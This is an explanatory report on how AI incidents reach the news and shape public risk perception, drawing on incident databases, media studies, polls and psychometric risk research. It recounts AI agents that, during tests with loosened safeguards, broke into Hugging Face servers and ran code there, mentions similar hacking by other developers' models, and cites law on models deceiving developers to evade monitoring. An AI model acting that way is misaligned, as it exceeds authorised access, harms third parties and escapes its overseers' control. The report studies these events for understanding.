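# Which AI incidents shape public perceptions of AI risk, and why

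## How an AI failure becomes a public fear: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail often and in many ways, but most people hear about only a few of these failures. The failures they hear about, and how they interpret them, affect how dangerous they think AI is. Psychologists and sociologists have studied how this happens with nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards since the 1970s, and most of the theory comes from that work. Research on AI is newer and less complete. It covers fairly well which incidents enter public records, and it includes many opinion polls, but it has much less on how those incidents affect public opinion.

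Attention to AI incidents can be very uneven. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test. The company called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By late August two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published a 91-page analysis of part of the episode.

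Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an automated system, MiDAS, to find benefit fraud. The system led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives a range of 20,000 to 40,000 and an error rate as high as 93%. People lost their benefits, and the state took wages and tax refunds from many of them. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the victims.

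MiDAS did much more harm to people than the other incident, but it is probably much less well known. This is a judgement from the coverage, as there seems to be no published poll about either. Neglect by journalists does not explain the difference well, because the AI Incident Database holds 14 reports on MiDAS, including the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan will settle 2015 unemployment false fraud lawsuit for $20 million* (2022). The average is about four reports per incident, based on the totals of 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents in Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

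Timing must be part of the answer, since MiDAS came years before ChatGPT, when few people followed AI. The label may matter too. Michigan's attorney general still wrote of "an automated system" in the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), although Michigan Public's *Attorneys in unemployment fraud cases join forces* (2020) had reported that the victims' lawyers wanted a state review of AI in government. Wrongful demands from government offices were also already familiar, whereas software that breaks into another company during a test was new to almost everyone.

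### Incidents, perceived risk and alignment risk

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or came close to it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database includes them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm, and for several of these categories the harm must be "serious". California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone yet. In such an event, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke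 this, and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The wide definition suits the study of public perception because a near miss can frighten people even when it harms no one. But it makes counting awkward, since MiDAS and a single bad answer from a chatbot each count as one incident in the database.

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be. The technical notion of risk is different. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, take theirs from the US standards agency NIST, which combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

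risk = probability × severity

On this formula, an accident with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people is as risky as one that is certain to kill one person a year, because both come to one expected death a year. Most people would feel differently about the two, and that need not be a mistake. They may doubt the estimate of one in 1,000, or care whether the victims had any choice. People's ratings of hazards also depend heavily on qualities the formula leaves out, such as dread and unfamiliarity.

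For AI, the technical figure is often hard to get. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots fail US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, either by encouraging the harm or by not discouraging it. They estimated about 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought this support grew faster, from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to a third. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, and they count bad replies whether or not an injury followed. Even so, a newspaper reader could reasonably conclude from the rising number of cases that the danger was growing, and an analyst could reasonably answer that each conversation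 was getting safer because a smaller share went wrong.

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions its developers and users did not want. The Hugging Face breach is an example. A scam that uses a cloned voice generally is not, since the system does exactly what its user wants. MiDAS is a borderline case. Its official purpose did not include making false accusations, but the problem looks more like a bad fraud test that nobody checked than like software developing its own method of reaching a goal. An incident can therefore change perceived risk a lot while revealing very little about alignment risk, and the public may hardly react to a revealing alignment failure.

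### Four steps, and what drops out at each

An incident has to get through four steps before it can have a lasting effect on what people fear: it reaches the news, people judge it alarming, they take it as a sign of something about AI in general, and then they retell and remember it.

Many AI failures never come to a journalist's attention. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel, in which someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The databases depend mostly on news reports, so the early steps apply to the news as well. Even a leading AI company can fail to detect an incident at first. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

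According to Mengesha and colleagues, AI incidents reach the public most easily when they are sudden, dramatic, new and unmistakably about AI. Slow or scattered harm mostly does not reach the public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, predicts that the news will miss many such incidents because they are technical and nobody dies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that coverage will also decline as AI becomes routine. These claims all concern AI directly, but much of this is informed expectation, and nobody has a full list of AI failures to compare with the news.

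Readers who come across an incident may not be concerned, because the harm seems small, ordinary, or the victim's own fault, or because they don't see what went wrong. Li and colleagues gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios that drew on reported incidents. Participants widely knew of faults visible in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of less visible ones, such as those in how developers collect and use data.

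Someone alarmed by an incident may still blame one company or state agency and think no worse of AI. Spillover, the transfer of a judgement about one AI system to other AI systems, seems to require at least that people know the system involved was AI, and often they have not known. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey in which only 28% of US adults correctly classed Netflix or Amazon recommendations as AI, and an international survey from October 2022 in which 41% of respondents were unaware that common tools used AI. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and recognition has probably improved since. Their findings are consistent with the case of MiDAS, which received press coverage but which many readers may have put down to government incompetence.

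People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It therefore matters which incidents people retell. An event that filled the news for a week has lost most of its influence on that judgment if nobody can name it a year later. The evidence for this comes largely from subjects other than AI.

Losses at the four steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all incidents reach the news, and that people find half of those alarming, take half of the alarming ones as a sign about AI in general, and remember half of those. One incident in sixteen would survive all four steps. An incident's obscurity alone does not show at which step it was lost. The steps also do not always happen in order, since a trial or settlement can put an old event back in the news years later, as the MiDAS lawsuit did.

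### Kinds of incident

Six kinds of incident differ enough in their public effect to need separate treatment:

- Fatal vehicle crashes: a car that drives itself, or partly drives itself, kills someone.
- Deaths linked to chatbots: a person dies, often by suicide, after confiding in a chatbot, and the family holds its maker partly responsible.
- Agents acting outside their limits: an AI system with a task to do takes steps that nobody authorised, as at Hugging Face.
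- Deliberate misuse: people use AI to deceive or hurt others, for example with scams or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).
- Comic errors: a chatbot produces something absurd, such as the claim that no African country's name starts with K, which Li and colleagues took from a real incident.
- Quiet administrative errors: an automated decision wrongly penalises or refuses large numbers of people, as with MiDAS.

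These categories are based on what a newspaper reader would notice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) instead sorts more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database by cause, with categories such as misuse, AI failure and failure of human oversight. A category in one scheme can include incidents from several categories in the other. A fatal crash, for example, can be caused by the software, by the person who should have been watching the road, or by both. The paper also points to harms that don't fit in a list of incidents because they rarely happen as distinct events, such as the effect on education of relying too heavily on AI.

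Agents acting outside their limits are the clearest case of alignment risk on the list. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Hearing, remembering, worrying, ranking

"Public impact" can mean at least four things. Awareness is having heard of an incident. Memory is being able to recall it later. Concern is how worried people say they are when surveyed about AI. Salience is how highly they rank AI among the problems that matter to them, especially when nobody has prompted them. One person could recognise the Hugging Face breach from a description, be unable to name any AI incident without help, tell a pollster that AI worries them, and still say the cost of living is the country's biggest problem.

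Each outcome needs its own survey question. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. That figure measures awareness of a type of fault, not whether the fault bothers them. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, but the poll had just raised the subject, so the finding cannot show how often respondents otherwise think about AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that, across 189 studies from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 4% about emotions and 7% about behaviour.

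The outcomes do not move together, so one cannot stand in for the rest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US survey from June and July, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 29% expected it to affect the country badly over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard that much and 54% expected a bad effect. In this comparison, the group that had heard more worried less. The pattern reverses when the same sample is split by age. Adults under 30 had heard more than those aged 65 and over (89% against 69%) and were also more likely to expect a bad effect (47% against 30%). Use and age clearly explain some of these differences, which is reason enough not to infer concern from awareness.

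These measures can also change independently over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked nearly all the same people the same questions in February and March and again in the summer. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI barely changed (78% before, 76% after), and the share expecting harm to the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Interviewing ended on July 19, two days before Axios reported OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach, so that story cannot have caused the increase. If pollsters had asked only the data-centre question a week later, they might well have attributed the increase to the story.

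## Which AI failures reach the news

The first of the four steps, reaching the news, has several stages. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, an incident must first be detected, attributed to AI, recorded and disclosed. News stories mostly appear at disclosure, so an incident usually has to pass all four stages before the public hears about it. In two further stages, which matter mainly to researchers who count incidents, a database has to pick up the report and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The funnel is a model, and Mengesha and colleagues did not measure how many incidents fail at each stage.

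One example of an incident that would probably stay hidden is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that marks down people from certain postcodes. No rejected applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. A chatbot in the United States that gives a shocking answer is much more likely to reach the news, because the answer goes viral and the company issues a statement. Other incidents fall between these two cases. A biased algorithm may come to light only because someone sues, and a government may keep quiet about an incident connected with terrorism.

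Wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match are poorly recorded. By the end of 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights group, had documented ten, but it could list only arrests that had reached a court or the press. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face searches up to April 2023, but state and local police run most such searches, and nobody keeps a full count of those. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably well above ten, but Mengesha and colleagues found no basis for an estimate.

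### Why the biases multiply

Several factors bias which AI failures reach the news, including how visible the harm is, whether the people who know about it have a reason to disclose it, how much the story appeals to the media, where the failure happened and in what language, and whether the victims can make themselves heard.

Victims speaking publicly can matter more to news coverage than the strength of the evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) follows a case from Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-made nude images of high-school girls reportedly circulated among students in 2023. The police did not have the images. But parents organised meetings and pressed the school to act, the local council acknowledged the incident, and British news outlets then picked up the story. A 14-year-old who said she was one of the victims went to Washington with her mother to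 campaign for a new law. The rejected borrowers in the credit example would find it harder to organise, because they would not know who the other victims were.

Mengesha and colleagues write that these biases "compound multiplicatively". To see how much that can matter, suppose that 1,000 dramatic harms and 1,000 equally serious slow ones happen in the same year.

| Stage | Dramatic harms that pass | Dramatic harms left | Slow harms that pass | Slow harms left |
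|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.9 | 810 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 729 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | about 365 | 0.1 | 3 |

The dramatic harms have advantages of 3, 4.5, 1.8 and 5 to one over the slow harms at the four stages. Multiplied together, these mean the public would hear of about 120 dramatic harms for every slow one, even though the two were equally common. Better journalism alone would not fix this, because readers would still learn of only 30 in 1,000 slow harms if reporters published every one that had left a record.

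When an agent acts outside its limits, the incident is probably easy to attribute to AI, and its novelty helps it get media coverage. Detection and disclosure are harder because much of the evidence is in the developer's own logs. OpenAI took a week to discover the Hugging Face breach, and an agent that hid its actions would be harder to catch. The number of alignment failures the public hears about may therefore depend largely on how closely developers look and how much they choose to publish. This is an inference from these stages, as there seem to be no measurements.

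### What the incident collections contain

Researchers who study public AI incidents mostly use three collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository, an independent catalogue of AI incidents and controversies. People send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. A group of 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions, and most contributors send in what they happen to read. The OECD monitor uses software to sort clusters of news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

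Much of the gap in incidents comes from the method. The OECD software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later can count as a new event. It also includes general articles about a trend. To estimate chatbot failures involving suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. The monitor's total therefore partly reflects the number of articles published, not just the number of AI failures.

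Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Each incident had between one and 58 reports. Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of reports to measure media attention, because a single prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such contributor told the researchers that searches ended when new articles added nothing of interest or time ran out. The 14 reports on MiDAS, the Michigan fraud-detection system, show that journalists covered the affair, but for the same reason they are poor evidence that it got more coverage than most incidents.

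Large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Tesla crashes accounted for 41 incidents and scams for 44, and almost all of the scams used deepfakes. Seven incidents involved ShotSpotter, a product that US police use to locate gunfire, but Richards and colleagues suspect that a few editors' interests explain some of the attention to police technology.

Reactions to incidents were also uneven. The database tags some reports as "responses". This label is meant for official statements by the companies involved, but editors have also used it for reactions from victims and lawmakers. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues found only one response to government uses of AI, even though the harms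 included wrongful arrests. They suggest that people mobilised over deepfakes partly because the victims had no legal remedy.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, all involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of causes. Malicious use was the most frequent cause, with 198 incidents, while hallucination was a cause in 56. The most frequent harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 incidents. Physical harm was recorded nine times, environmental harm twice and job loss once. Most incidents hurt someone who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake.

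Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so they capture little of the damage that builds up over years. Their data therefore cannot show that generative AI does almost no physical or environmental harm. Li and colleagues also expect sensational, easily understood harms such as deepfakes to be over-reported. They expect under-reporting where people hide their use of AI, as students and employees sometimes do, and where a company finds a problem during development and has no reason to publish it. Some of the coding instead leans towards severity, because the coders assumed the worst when a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. They did this for a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to have a dog put down.

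A newer and larger study has the same problem with slow harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They excluded duplicates, which matters because so many cases came from the OECD. Two people coded each incident separately. On a random sample of 150, their agreement about the category of harm was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement about the cause was 0.67, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional.

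Sexualisation of a child was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what appears in public reports and may not match what happens to children most often. The warning seems right, because a fake nude image that circulates in a school has a date, a victim and perhaps a police report, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot usually has none of these unless it ends in a crisis.

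### What news coverage emphasises

A lot of news about AI risk isn't about a particular incident, so the databases miss much of what readers see. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined broader coverage, using English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to identify 12,385 articles that reported negative impacts of AI and to sort those impacts into seven categories of risk, with some articles falling into more than one.

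Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 37.3% of the US articles, 44.6% of the South African ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people ranged from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The category closest to alignment risk, which mixes loss of control with ordinary unreliability, had the highest shares of the six countries in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Differences between countries were larger than chance would easily explain in every category except privacy and security.

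*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries and uses different categories. Societal risks, such as threats to jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks, which here include misaligned AI and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, and environmental risks in 1.86%. Coverage of existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa.

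Economic risks alone came up in about a quarter of the articles in the 27-country sample, whereas Li and colleagues found one case of job loss among 499 incidents. This is probably because journalists write about jobs mostly as a forecast or a trend, which incident databases don't record. The same may have been true of alignment risk, since the articles' coverage of existential risk was mainly warnings about the future, such as human extinction or AI that works against human interests. Both samples end in October 2024, before the break-ins of 2026 gave reporters actual events to describe, so the shares could be quite different now.

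The two studies cannot confirm each other independently, because they draw on the same news index over the same period. Both leave out articles that are paywalled or not in English, and the larger one has nothing from Latin America. GPT-4o also did worse with the larger study's categories, putting 14.6% of 1,060 human-labelled impacts into a plainly wrong category. A gap as wide as the one between societal and environmental risks should survive errors of that size, but a difference of one or two percentage points between regions may not.

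A news outlet's political leaning also matters. For the US part of the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues measured it with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets on a left–right scale.

| Risk, as a share of US articles on AI's negative impacts | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
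| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The high figure for discrimination in right-leaning outlets reflects different complaints from those in left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini depicting the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. On AI safety, the right-leaning outlets focused on catastrophe and loss of control, and the left-leaning ones on weak safeguards. Two Americans could therefore both read a lot about AI's dangers and form rather different ideas of what AI does wrong. The right-leaning group is small, at about 460 of 7,893 articles. Centre-right outlets did not share its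 low interest in economic risks, and covered social, economic and environmental risks more than any other group, at 40.2%.

The amount of AI coverage has also changed greatly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. An AI failure in 2023 probably had a better chance of being reported than the same failure two years earlier. A rising count of incidents can therefore reflect more failures, more use of AI, more interest from journalists, or a mixture.

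### Measuring what the news leaves out

Readers of a database built from news articles can't distinguish a harm that nobody reported from one that never happened, because neither appears. Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two lists. If two lists hold 100 cases each and have 50 in common, the estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 50, or 200. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases draw on many of the same news stories, so comparing two of them would give too large an overlap and too low an estimate.

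A count of harmful incidents that does not depend on news interest would be much more useful. Dividing the number of incidents in the news by that count would give the share that reached the news. Comparing this share across kinds of incident would show which kinds are more likely to be reported.

Self-driving cars have an incident count that doesn't depend on news coverage, because the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. It recorded 537 crashes with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving only property damage. The 2025 figure equals about 70% of all the incidents in the AI Incident Database, although the regulator may hold more than one report on the same crash. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of miles driven rose from about 57 million in 2024 to 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million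 miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 while the total nearly doubled.

Fraud figures are less complete. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. For the same year, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database on investment scams that used deepfakes. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since one entry can cover many victims and not every complaint involved a deepfake. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. If that rate still held, 4,400 complaints would represent roughly 92,000 victims.

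Companies have the best data on harm in private conversations. For example, the estimate of chatbot failures involving suicide and self-harm is based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For harms that are already widespread, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys instead.

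For alignment failures, the closest equivalent would be a complete set of reports from developers, along with some measure of how much work their agents do. The law provides only part of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, but neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically on AI incidents. Regulators could therefore have a fairly good record of serious alignment failures without the public ever seeing it.

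## Dread and unfamiliarity: how people rate hazards

An incident in the news has to alarm people before it can change what they fear. The psychometric paradigm is psychologists' standard method for explaining why some hazards alarm people more than others. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new or how deadly each one seems, then work out which qualities go with high perceived risk. Most of the findings concern hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and handguns. The few studies that apply the method to AI mostly cover AI in general or broad uses of it, rather than particular failures.

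### How the method works

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly about risks and benefits, as an alternative to Chauncey Starr's proposal to infer from economic data how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation. Each participant judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power, and then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales.

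The scales covered these qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far a person can avoid harm through skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
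- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then average everyone's answers, which gives each hazard nine numbers. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the study, run online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The table gives some of its averages for four of the 30 items. Participants scored overall risk by giving the least risky item 10 points and an item they thought twice as risky 20.

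| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread (7 = most) | Kills many at once (7 = most) | Fatal (7 = certain) | Unknown to those exposed (7 = most) | Delayed (7 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.36 | 4.04 | 5.53 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 5.71 | 3.59 | 4.39 |
| Bicycles | 20 | 1.61 | 2.33 | 3.42 | 2.22 | 3.14 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 2.60 | 5.04 | 5.65 |

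Of all the items, participants thought food colouring had the risks that exposed people knew least about, yet it tied for the lowest overall risk rating. Handguns had the highest rating, though participants thought people knew the risks very well.

Many of the nine scales overlap, so researchers simplify them with factor analysis, which finds groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score, or factor. In the 2013 data, people tended to dread hazards they thought were fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and hazards they thought could kill many people at once (0.68). Hazards rated as less well known to the people exposed also tended to be rated as less well known to science (0.85). Dread was only weakly related to how well the people exposed were thought to know the risk (−0.19).

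These groups form the two main factors, dread and unknown risk. Dread, in this technical sense, includes catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary harm, as well as the gut feeling itself. Unknown risk includes new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood harm. Psychologists say that a quality "loads" on the factor it varies with. Researchers can score each hazard on both factors and plot it on a map, with dread along the bottom and unknown risk up the side. Nuclear power is far to the right, bicycles are at the bottom left, and food colouring is at the top left.

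Risk characteristics do not always group in the same way. In 1978 involuntary exposure was grouped with unknown risk, but in 2013 it contributed more to dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four subjects, catastrophe, fatality and the feeling of dread formed one factor, and the two scales on what the public and scientists know formed another. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

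This is a problem for using the method on alignment risk, because much of the worry about alignment is about control. On the standard scale, people rate only whether they can avoid death or injury "by personal skill or diligence". A careful user might feel quite safe with a chatbot and still believe that its developers can't control it, and a survey with only the standard scale wouldn't measure that second belief.

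### Dread matters more than unfamiliarity

Slovic concluded in *Perception of risk* (1987) that dread was the more important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Unknown risk was less closely related to both. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) extends the finding about dread to a computing technology, but its dread score included riskiness itself, so a close match with perceived risk isn't very surprising.

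Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) ran a much bigger test in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. Their data set, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were on a scale from −100 to 100, and another sample of 2,360 rated the items on the nine qualities. Each participant saw only part of the list.

Two components, which are roughly equivalent to factors, captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine qualities. The first, which looked like dread, explained most of that variation and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained barely more than the third. Ratings of how new a risk was, and of how well people knew it, correlated with the first component at least as strongly as with the second. Dread therefore remained a strong dimension when the list grew from 30 items to 1,004, but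 unknown risk no longer looked clearly separate.

The nine qualities together accounted for about 82% of the differences in average perceived risk. That rose to 91% when Hussain and colleagues added data on which words people associate with each other. These data seemed to capture emotions and everyday familiarity that the nine scales had missed.

Artificial intelligence was one of the 1,004 items, but Hussain and colleagues mention it only as an example and don't give its position on the map. They also finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT launched, so AI's position then would be a poor guide to its position now.

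High perceived risk may not lead to a demand for action. Fischhoff and colleagues asked participants how much safer each activity would have to become before they found it acceptable. According to the instructions for the 2013 version, an unacceptable risk calls for "serious action", such as legislation. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in risk for the activities they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet the average participant wanted almost no reduction. Perhaps that average combines people who wanted much stricter gun laws with people who would have accepted more risk. The sample of 75 participants is small, so the change is only tentative evidence, but it is a reason not to treat fear of AI as support for regulating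 it.

### Generative AI among other digital threats

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), an Italian study, is the clearest attempt to measure how people rate AI on dread and unfamiliarity. It surveyed 300 workers in April 2025, about half of them in the IT sector. Participants rated seven digital hazards for overall risk and on nine qualities, five for dread and four for unknown risk. All scores are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

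| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored well above every other item on unknown risk. It ranked fourth on dread, near the middle of a narrow range, and only internet browsing scored lower on overall risk.

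The choice of hazards probably explains part of this result. Malware and phishing are attacks by definition, whereas Carbone and colleagues described generative AI to participants as a technology that produces original text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. A question about AI agents that break into servers might have produced a very different score. The participants were workers who used digital tools in their jobs, so they don't represent Italians in general.

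Carbone and colleagues also found that individuals who considered AI more dreadful tended to rate it as riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. For unknown risk the correlation was −0.05, so people who found AI unfamiliar were no more likely than others to think it dangerous.

A correlation of 0.47 is much lower than the 0.82 in the Basel data, and the difference illustrates an old objection to the method. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that averages hide how much individuals differ, and so make the qualities look like better predictors than they are. When researchers average hundreds of answers, personal quirks and careless replies cancel out, so the resulting relationship between hazards can be real but still a poor guide to any one person's views. Squaring the correlations shows that dread accounts for about two thirds of the variation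 between average ratings in the Basel data, but only about 22% of the variation between individual Italians' ratings of generative AI. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is based on differences between 1,004 hazards and the second on differences between 300 people's views of a single hazard.

The Italian workers disagreed about AI more than about any other hazard on the list. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 1.55 points for the overall risk of generative AI and 0.84 for malware. An average of 3.94 could easily describe a group in which some people are quite frightened and others hardly at all. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four profiles by their levels of dread and unknown risk. The profiles differed in self-rated expertise and in how much safer than their peers people thought they were. AI was the least familiar hazard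 in all four.

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their data, which average over men and women and over young and old. This could matter a lot for a study of public reactions to AI incidents, since a small group that becomes very alarmed may organise and campaign while average concern barely changes.

### How the public and experts weigh risk against benefit

People judge a technology by more than its risks. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 statements on what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 statements on how likely the outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

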